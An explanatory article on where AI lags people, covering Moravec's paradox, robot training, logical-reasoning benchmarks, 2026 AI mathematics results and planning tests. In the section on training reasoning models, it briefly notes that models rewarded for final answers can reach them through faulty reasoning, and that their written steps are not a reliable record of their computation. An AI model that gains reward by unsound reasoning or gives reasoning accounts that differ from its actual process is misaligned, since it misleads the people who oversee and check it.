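# Which human skills AI still lacks: manipulation, logical reasoning and planning, and what progress in legged robots shows

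## What does it mean to say that AI is superhuman at some skills and lacks others?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, perceiving and moving. Its progress has been uneven. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, and in 1997 one beat the world chess champion in a match, but no robot of those decades could tidy a kitchen. Researchers have concluded from this record that AI is superhuman in many narrow domains, which are tasks with fixed rules, inputs and measures of success, but remains weak at three things that ordinary people do all day. The first is manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects through contact, usually with an arm and a hand or gripper. The second is logical reasoning, which means drawing the conclusions that follow from what one already knows. The third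 is planning, which means choosing in advance a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made this claim for years. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives his favourite comparison: a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the best self-driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably than people. Later that year he published a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In its abstract, reproduced in Benzon's *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asks how machines could learn to reason and plan. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), Dawid and LeCun credited machine learning with expert play at Go and chess, but wrote that most current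 systems "cannot reason or plan".

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture from March 2024, LeCun (2024) called AI superhuman in some narrow domains but described its reasoning and planning as limited. He added that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, which no robot could do. He still held most of this view two years later, when he said in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that current systems do not come close to animals in their understanding of the physical world and their ability to plan.

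In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built and sold robots for decades, observed that he could pull his car keys out of his pocket without looking but would not let a robot try. The gripper his company sold in 2017 had the same basic design as the one he had programmed at Stanford in 1977, with two parallel fingers that slide together.

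### Better than which humans, and at what?

"Better than humans" can mean several things, depending on which humans are the comparison and what is measured. People who call a chess program superhuman are comparing it with the world champion. LeCun compares machines with a ten-year-old child or a seventeen-year-old driver when he describes what they lack. Brooks recalls a program by James Slagle that outperformed MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam in 1961, but undergraduates are neither the best mathematicians nor typical people. From here on, "superhuman" means better than the best humans on a stated measure, such as speed or score, and not necessarily on any other.

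Machines outperform people most easily on speed. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that many language models, which are networks trained to predict text, can take in 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. No person can do this so quickly, but a person given several hours might still give better answers.

Reliability is a separate matter, and it becomes more important as tasks get longer. LeCun's 2024 argument against language models depends on this. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never is. The formula assumes that errors are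 independent and can't be corrected. Both assumptions are open to doubt, since a writer who notices a mistake can fix it. The formula fits a dishwashing robot better, because the robot can't undo breaking a plate. If it handles each dish correctly 95 percent of the time, it gets through twenty dishes without a mishap in about 36 percent of attempts.

A skill can also be judged by the range of situations in which it works. Dawid and LeCun wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars worked well on fully mapped roads, in good weather and with many sensors, which is far from driving anywhere without human attention. LeCun's figure of twenty hours instead measures how fast a learner improves. Teenagers do learn to drive faster than machines, but a system that needed a million times more practice could still become the better driver.

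LeCun pointed out to Manyika that a $30 gadget will beat almost anyone at chess. A modern game program has one component that proposes promising moves and another that scores the resulting positions, so it can discard most possibilities and search the rest. It chooses moves better, faster and more reliably than people do, but it cannot pick up a bishop because it has no camera or arm. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in 2016, a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board.

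A chess program plans, because it chooses a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. LeCun's own account of search in games recognizes this, so his claim that machines lack planning must be about situations where nobody has supplied the rules. To plan, a system needs what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an imagined action. The rules of chess are a perfect world model, but nobody has written one for a kitchen. Reasoning programs also depend on supplied rules. Slagle's program did calculus in 1961, but it could not have predicted whether a wet plate would slip.

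This is also why exam results are poor evidence of a machine's competence, or at least a different kind of evidence. A person who passes a calculus exam almost certainly has a wider competence in the subject, and examiners take this for granted. Brooks argues that the same inference fails for a program, which may be able to answer the exam questions without that wider competence.

### Moravec's paradox

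The best-known version of the claim comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), which AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes at length, he observed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but found it difficult or impossible to build a machine that could perceive its surroundings and move about as well as a one-year-old child. Moravec's paradox now refers to the broader idea that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and the reverse.

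Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, made a similar point about self-knowledge when he wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice mental processes that work clumsily, such as long division, and overlook those that work flawlessly. Brooks wrote in 2002 that early AI researchers took intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and symbolic integration. They did not count walking on two legs or telling a coffee cup from a chair, he said, which children of four or five do without effort.

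Moravec thought the gap was temporary. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) compared the best computer-controlled robots to the simpler invertebrates and predicted that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade would make reptile-like machines possible. In 1997 he pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the peaks, and computer performance as rising water. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the rate that researchers get faster hardware.

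Moravec and LeCun classify reasoning differently. Moravec counted it among the skills that are easy for machines. LeCun cited Moravec's paradox on the slide about dishwashers, but elsewhere in the same lecture he counted reasoning among the things machines lack. Both can be right only if Moravec meant formal reasoning within given rules and LeCun meant reasoning about an open-ended world.

### Three explanations

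Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Sensing and moving have "a billion years of experience" behind them, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had time to make the old skills extremely good, and people mistake them for simple ones because they run without conscious effort. Abstract thought feels hard because humans have not yet mastered it, so a machine has less to do to match them.

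Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, thinks this is partly right. As a counterexample, he notes that communication is old in evolutionary terms, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. He argues that a skill's age matters only if selection for it was also strong, as it was for seeing and moving. He also points out that the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and the brain about 100 trillion synapses, so genes cannot specify the individual connections. Evolution must have shaped the brain's layout and how it learns, and each child learns the rest. If so, Moravec was too literal in describing ancestral experience as stored in the brain.

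Erdil also explains why the pattern surprises people. Where selection has been strong, humans end up much alike, and people judge a task hard when the best performers far outdo the median person. Mathematics therefore looks hard, while picking up a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. His rough forecasting rule is that AI should take over a task earlier when the gap between the median and the best performers, at equal training time, is wider. This account is speculative, as he says, but the simpler version, in which a skill's age alone sets its difficulty, can be checked. Animals were walking hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands, so on that version robots should master hands before legs.

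A second explanation is tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to state how, so nobody can give a programmer the rules to write down. This accounts well for the failures of hand-written programs, but less well for the failures of programs that learn from examples. Strong Go players cannot fully state what makes a position good, yet AlphaGo learned to judge positions.

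The third explanation concerns the supply of examples to learn from. People had already written an enormous amount of text before anyone thought of training a machine on it. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a language model is trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He compared this with what a child sees in 16,000 waking hours by the age of four. With 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about 10 bytes a second, the child receives some 10^15 bytes, or 50 times the data in the text.

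Erdil asserts the opposite, that current systems use much more data than the brain. The two claims measure data differently. The model has read more text than any person could, but the child has taken in more bytes through sight than the model has through text. The byte count probably overstates the child's data, since much of what the eye sends is repeated from a moment before. Neither kind of data helps a robot much, because it needs records of movements and forces together with their effects on the object, and people have never had a reason to write those down.

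### Was the pattern ever there?

All three explanations take for granted that there is a pattern to explain. Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had already called it a myth in 1983, five years before Moravec's book. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has made the fullest case against it, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) sums up his position: the paradox tells us more about the values of AI technologists than about the facts. Nobody, he argues in the essay for AI as Normal Technology, has ever taken a sample of tasks, measured how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotted the result. Researchers have looked at the tasks that interest them. His examples fill four boxes:

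| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices or hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve tasks that are easy for both humans and machines every day, but few people write about them. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they see no way to make progress on them. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other, will find that human and machine difficulty run in opposite directions, even if that isn't true across all tasks.

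The objection seriously weakens the paradox as a general law, and so weakens any forecast that predicts the order of future breakthroughs from how hard people find each skill. Narayanan also has a good historical example of how a skill can look very hard for decades because one ingredient is missing. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until around 2012, when performance at recognising objects jumped. The main ideas behind that jump dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. The missing ingredient was the use of graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations at once.

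The objection weakens the narrower observation less. A program did beat students at calculus in 1961, and Brooks would not trust a robot with his pocket in 2018. Tic-tac-toe has no bearing on either fact. Narayanan would replace Moravec's line with one between closed domains with fully specified rules and open domains without them. He suspects that AI gets good at chess because every game produces a quick and accurate verdict, which no one can provide for millions of legal arguments. This is also a hypothesis, but it is more useful because it directs attention to how a machine gets its practice.

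### How a machine acquires a physical skill

Physical tasks are hard for robots partly because joints and objects can move in so many ways. Each independent way of moving is called a degree of freedom. A door has one because it can only swing, while a loose cup has six because it can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. A chess program chooses from a few dozen legal moves and can compute for a long time before each one, but a robot arm with seven joints needs a continuous value for every joint many times a second.

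The policy is the part of the system that makes those choices. It is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. LeCun (2022) contrasted a policy that "computes an action reactively" with a slower mode, in which the system proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome with a world model and adjusts the sequence before it moves. This slower mode is planning, and a robot can have a very good policy without being able to plan.

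One of the two main ways to train a policy is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to increase that reward. In a board game, the reward may come only with the final win or loss, so the training method has to estimate how much each move contributed to the result. Games suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can play them repeatedly and in parallel. Dawid and LeCun point out that in the physical world each action takes time and resources, and a mistake in driving a car can kill someone.

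The alternative is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce actions recorded from human demonstrations. The policy then starts from competent behaviour instead of random movements. However, people have to produce the demonstrations, and the policy may fail in situations the demonstrations don't include.

Many demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator's commands and the robot's camera images form the training data. Robot videos are easy to misread because a teleoperated robot can appear autonomous. A video of a robot folding a shirt under remote control is good evidence that its motors and fingers can make the movements, but the operator provides the skill.

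## Can AI systems reason logically?

Deductive reasoning draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. For example, in a puzzle about liars, Anna, Ben and Clara each either always lie or always tell the truth. Anna says that Ben is a liar. Ben says that Clara is a liar. Clara says that Anna and Ben are both liars. To find out who is lying, we can assume one possibility and see what follows. If Anna tells the truth, then Ben is a liar, so what he says about Clara is false and Clara tells the truth. But Clara says that Anna is a liar, which contradicts the assumption. Anna must therefore be a liar. That makes Ben truthful and Clara a liar, which is consistent because Clara's statement that both Anna and Ben are liars is false.

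A correct answer doesn't prove that the solver reasoned. Language models learn from text that includes many puzzles of this kind with their solutions, so a model may be repeating what it has read. To check, researchers change the puzzle's details but keep its logic. They might rename the speakers Tom, Priya and Yusuf, and add that Priya is two years older than Tom. Anyone who worked out the first version can work out this one, because the names and ages don't matter. A system that relies on remembered text may give a wrong answer when the names change, or try to use the age difference in its solution.

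Researchers can also change the logic while keeping almost all the words. If Clara says instead that exactly one of Anna and Ben is a liar, all three answers flip, so Anna and Clara tell the truth and Ben lies. A system that repeats the familiar solution will get every speaker wrong. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles like this, set on an island of truthful "knights" and lying "knaves", and changes either one term in a speaker's statement or the whole statement.

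### The failures of 2024

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to arithmetic and produced some of the best-known evidence that language models can't reason. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling each template in 50 ways gave them 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra clauses that require more work, and another version with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They asked each of 25 models to work step by step, usually after showing it eight solved examples.

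The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Phi-3-mini and Gemma2-9b-it are small models from Microsoft and Google, and the other three are from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
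| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the strongest models' scores. Even the drops among weaker models may be noise, because critics have argued for a different statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under it.

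Adding the irrelevant clause hurt performance far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question was about the price of some school supplies and included the fact that prices had been 10 percent lower the year before, and o1-preview used the old prices.

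Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying steps from their training data and could not reason logically. The kiwi mistake fits that theory, because many school problems ask the reader to subtract whatever comes after "but". Another explanation is that the models misread the sentence to mean that small kiwis don't count, then did the arithmetic correctly, since 185 is the right total under that assumption. The results for o1-preview also fit the copying theory badly, since adding two clauses that called for real work lowered its score by only two points.

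### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 models were early examples of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps help because a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. If it has to name the liars in a logic puzzle immediately, it must work through all the cases with that limited computation. If it first writes "suppose Anna tells the truth", that sentence becomes part of its input, and it can work out the next consequence from there.

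Users can get some of this benefit by asking an ordinary model to show its steps, but developers can get much more through reinforcement learning. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number or code that must pass a test, and reward the model for correct answers. If checking intermediate results or abandoning a failed approach leads to more correct answers, the model learns to do it more often without a programmer specifying how.

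LeCun's formula for compounding errors assumed that a model can't correct its own mistakes, so it applies poorly to a system that has learned to do so. The method also fits Narayanan's suggestion that AI got good at chess because a finished game provides quick and accurate feedback, as a numerical answer does.

But rewarding a model for its final answer does not directly check the steps. The model can earn the reward with faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The written steps also need not be the ones that produced the answer, so they are not a reliable record of the computation.

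After training, developers can use more computation on a hard question by letting the model write for longer or by running many copies that exchange messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI used 64 copies for just under an hour on a problem in graph theory. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 copies on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that they produced about 130 billion tokens.

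A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so programs called proof checkers check its steps instead. To use Lean, the proof checker most widely used in recent AI work, an author writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its systems to write such proofs. However, Lean cannot check whether the code states the theorem the author intended. For example, someone who mistyped Clara's statement as "exactly one of Anna and Ben is a liar" could obtain a valid proof that Ben is a liar.

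### Exam scores

Scores on difficult mathematics exams have risen very quickly since 2024. Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31 percent in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38 percent.

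In September 2026 OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The score is not exactly comparable with the earlier 38 percent, because Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults affecting two of the original problems.

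Epoch ran the tests of the three earlier models itself. OpenAI advertises the result for its own model, GPT-6 Astra, rounding it to 98 percent in *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it could not, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

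Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

Some other well-known tests are less informative about deduction. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many academic fields, so it tests specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. GPT-6 Astra comes last on it among the models in OpenAI's own tables, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. This is induction, which means drawing a conclusion that the examples support but don't guarantee. On its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9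 percent depending on the software that ran it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Open problems

The answers to an exam might be somewhere in a model's training data. An open problem in mathematics is a better test because nobody knows the answer, provided that the problem really is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found them in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

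Within a year the claims had become much harder to dismiss. The graph theory problem of July 2026 was the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, which asks, roughly, whether every network has a set of loops that together run along each connection exactly twice. Mathematicians had worked on it for about 50 years. The Decoder reported that Bloom called the AI-written solution "a very nice proof". He said people could have found it in the 1980s, because it needs only known tools and one counterintuitive twist. A mathematician might have tried the obvious version and given up when it failed, while the model kept trying small variations. Bloom also complained that the manuscript didn't mention a 1983 paper that contains the core ideas.

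On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the claims. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42 percent. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so it claims some result on roughly 9 percent. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The number of attempts and the amount of computing are OpenAI's own figures, and it published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

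Leech and colleagues also found that only 21 percent of the results rest on a counterexample, which a computer might discover by trying many cases. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, which requires an argument.

The most thoroughly checked result of 2026 came six weeks later. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann formulated this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers spent the next day testing it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

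- Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

This was joint work by Alpöge and Claude, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

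Solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve is superhuman performance, at least on those problems, but it doesn't show how often a system fails. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measured this under fixed conditions, giving five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and $300 of computing per problem. Each system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none. A model with a nearly perfect exam score thus failed on almost all of these problems, though no mathematician was known to have solved any of them either.

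### Where the errors are

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after it published them. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two built on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company corrected fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

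More errors probably remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain mistakes, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version, which make up more than half, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found a Lean proof for only one.

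An AI model's mathematical results need checking even when another model has assessed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports asking GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about one of the most prominent results and getting the answer that it was "a serious hallucination". Either the manuscript or this answer was wrong, and OpenAI models produced both.

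Lean catches sign errors, but only in the argument written in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The computer had therefore not checked the argument that mathematicians were trying to read. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

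Another mismatch affects a November result in which OpenAI claims to have proved a limit on how quickly any method can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the paper covers methods that use division, but the Lean code covers only those that don't.

People still have to compare a formal statement with the original problem, but they can do so without following the whole proof. Five physicists did this for OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. They confirmed that the Lean version addressed the right problem and said they were satisfied. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

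### Has the gap closed, or moved?

The claim that AI can't reason logically is out of date in mathematics. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves defined logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, requiring novelty to exclude memorised solutions. A valid proof of a previously unproved conjecture meets that definition.

Bloom's remarks on the Cycle Double Cover proof suggest the objection that these systems mostly recombine ideas from existing papers. Scientific American reported that experts said much the same about two of the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026. This is a good reason to doubt the systems' originality but a weak one to doubt that they reason, because human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, and a new combination of old ideas still has to be valid at every step.

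Others would say that AI now lags behind people mainly on questions whose answers no program can check. The best argument is that reinforcement learning requires each attempt to be graded, and legal arguments and medical diagnoses can rarely be graded quickly. The October 2026 manuscripts fit this argument, since the proofs mathematicians doubt are mainly those that Lean has not checked.

Direct evidence is harder to find. GSM-Symbolic tested models from 2024 and earlier, so its results can't establish that GPT-6 Astra would make the same mistakes. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games to itself as logical rules, which suggests that its logical reasoning carries over to some situations where nobody has supplied the premises.

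Both views can be right, because deducing a conclusion is a different task from choosing the premises. The liar puzzle includes all its premises, but in the kiwi question the solver has to decide whether small kiwis count, much as a lawyer has to decide which facts are relevant to a case. Several of the failures of 2024 and 2026 happened when a person or a system had to turn ordinary language into a precise statement, a step that Lean cannot check. LeCun's complaint about reasoning is also most convincing when it is applied to choosing premises. A robot clearing a dinner table has to get its premises, including whether the glass at the edge is empty, from a camera image.

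## Can AI systems plan?

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's preconditions true when it is taken. A planner has to deduce what would become true after each of many possible actions and choose among them, whereas the liar puzzle only requires deductions about fixed facts.

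### A problem with three blocks

Researchers have studied planning with toy blocks since the 1970s. Suppose that block C sits on block A, and that A and a third block, B, stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can lift one block at a time and put it down on the table or on another block. It can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on that block, and it can stack a block only on one that has nothing on top. Six actions solve the problem:

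| Step | Action | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put C on the table | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Lift B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Put B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Lift A | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6 | Put A on B | A on B, B on C |

The difficulty is the order of the moves. A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C aside and puts A on B, but then it can't lift B onto C because A is on top of B. If it starts with "B on C" while C is still on A, then A ends up at the bottom of the tower. Either way, it has to undo the half of the goal it has achieved before it can achieve the other half.

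Researchers usually write such problems in a formal notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In a four-block example from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), the plan begins "(unstack b3 b1)", which matches step 1 above.

### Why search grows so fast

Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements, so a program can list them all and find the shortest route from one to another. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, ten have nearly 59 million, and twenty have more than 300 billion billion. No computer can list that many, so a planning program searches selectively, estimating how far each arrangement is from the goal and exploring those that seem closest first. A common way to get the estimate is to solve an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything, so a block with nothing on top still counts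 as clear after another block is placed on it. This version can be solved quickly, and the length of its solution is a rough guide to the length of the real one.

Programs of this kind outdid people on formal planning problems long before language models existed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used three of them as baselines in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, on problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The programs didn't solve every problem, but those they solved typically took only seconds on a single processor core. Machines therefore plan better than people once somebody has written down the states and actions, but people still have to do this for each new domain.

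### Language models take the same tests

A user can describe a problem to a language model in English, which seemed to offer a way to avoid this work. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether the resulting plans work. Its block-stacking tasks are small. According to Corrêa and colleagues, they have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. GPT-4, the strongest model the PlanBench team tested in 2023, still failed most of them.

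The team also wrote a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. It keeps the rules but replaces the words for the actions and relations, so nothing in the text suggests blocks. The change doesn't affect a planning program, which never used the meaning of the words. Some early language models could not solve any of the disguised problems, which suggested that they had relied on memorized text about stacking blocks.

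In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argued from such results that people who credited language models with planning had confused general knowledge about plans with the ability to produce one that can be carried out. A model may correctly state that travellers book a flight before a hotel and still propose a connection that leaves before the first flight lands. The paper proposes pairing the model with an external checker that tests every precondition of a plan. The model tries again if the plan fails. The combined system outputs only plans the checker has found valid, so its plans can be trusted even when the model is unreliable.

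Corrêa and colleagues tested how far these findings still held for newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking, the box-pushing game Sokoban and truck delivery, and generated 45 new problems in each so that no model could have seen the solutions. Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, but could not use tools. A separate program checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. In the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

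| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved when disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved eleven more problems than Scorpion Maidu, the planning program that won the competition's track for finding any valid plan. This lead was small, but the results differed widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about directing planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A planning program might also have solved more problems with more time or memory.

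Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems in the disguised version. In its written reasoning, it often identified four of the eight domains despite the random names, for instance by inferring that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban, so memory may have helped it there. But it never identified the other four domains, and in those it solved only seven fewer problems when they were disguised. The best language models can now plan without familiar words.

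The older planning programs keep other advantages. They never return an invalid plan, while a language model may, so users of language models still need the checker that Kambhampati recommended. The older programs also need less memory than DeepSeek-R1, which takes more than 1,000 gigabytes on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, but planning programs remain clearly better at finding the shortest one.

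A rising total benchmark score can also hide a skill that isn't improving. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) examines the pattern of right and wrong answers that three families of models gave on a planning benchmark. Two separate abilities explained the pattern best, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. One of them, which the paper calls structural enumeration, did not improve with larger models or with more computation per answer.

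### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, makes the best-known case against reasoning models' ability to plan. It tested models on four puzzles, each made gradually larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The researchers ran each model 25 times at every size, and a simulator checked every move.

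Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to nearly zero beyond that. Near this point the models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

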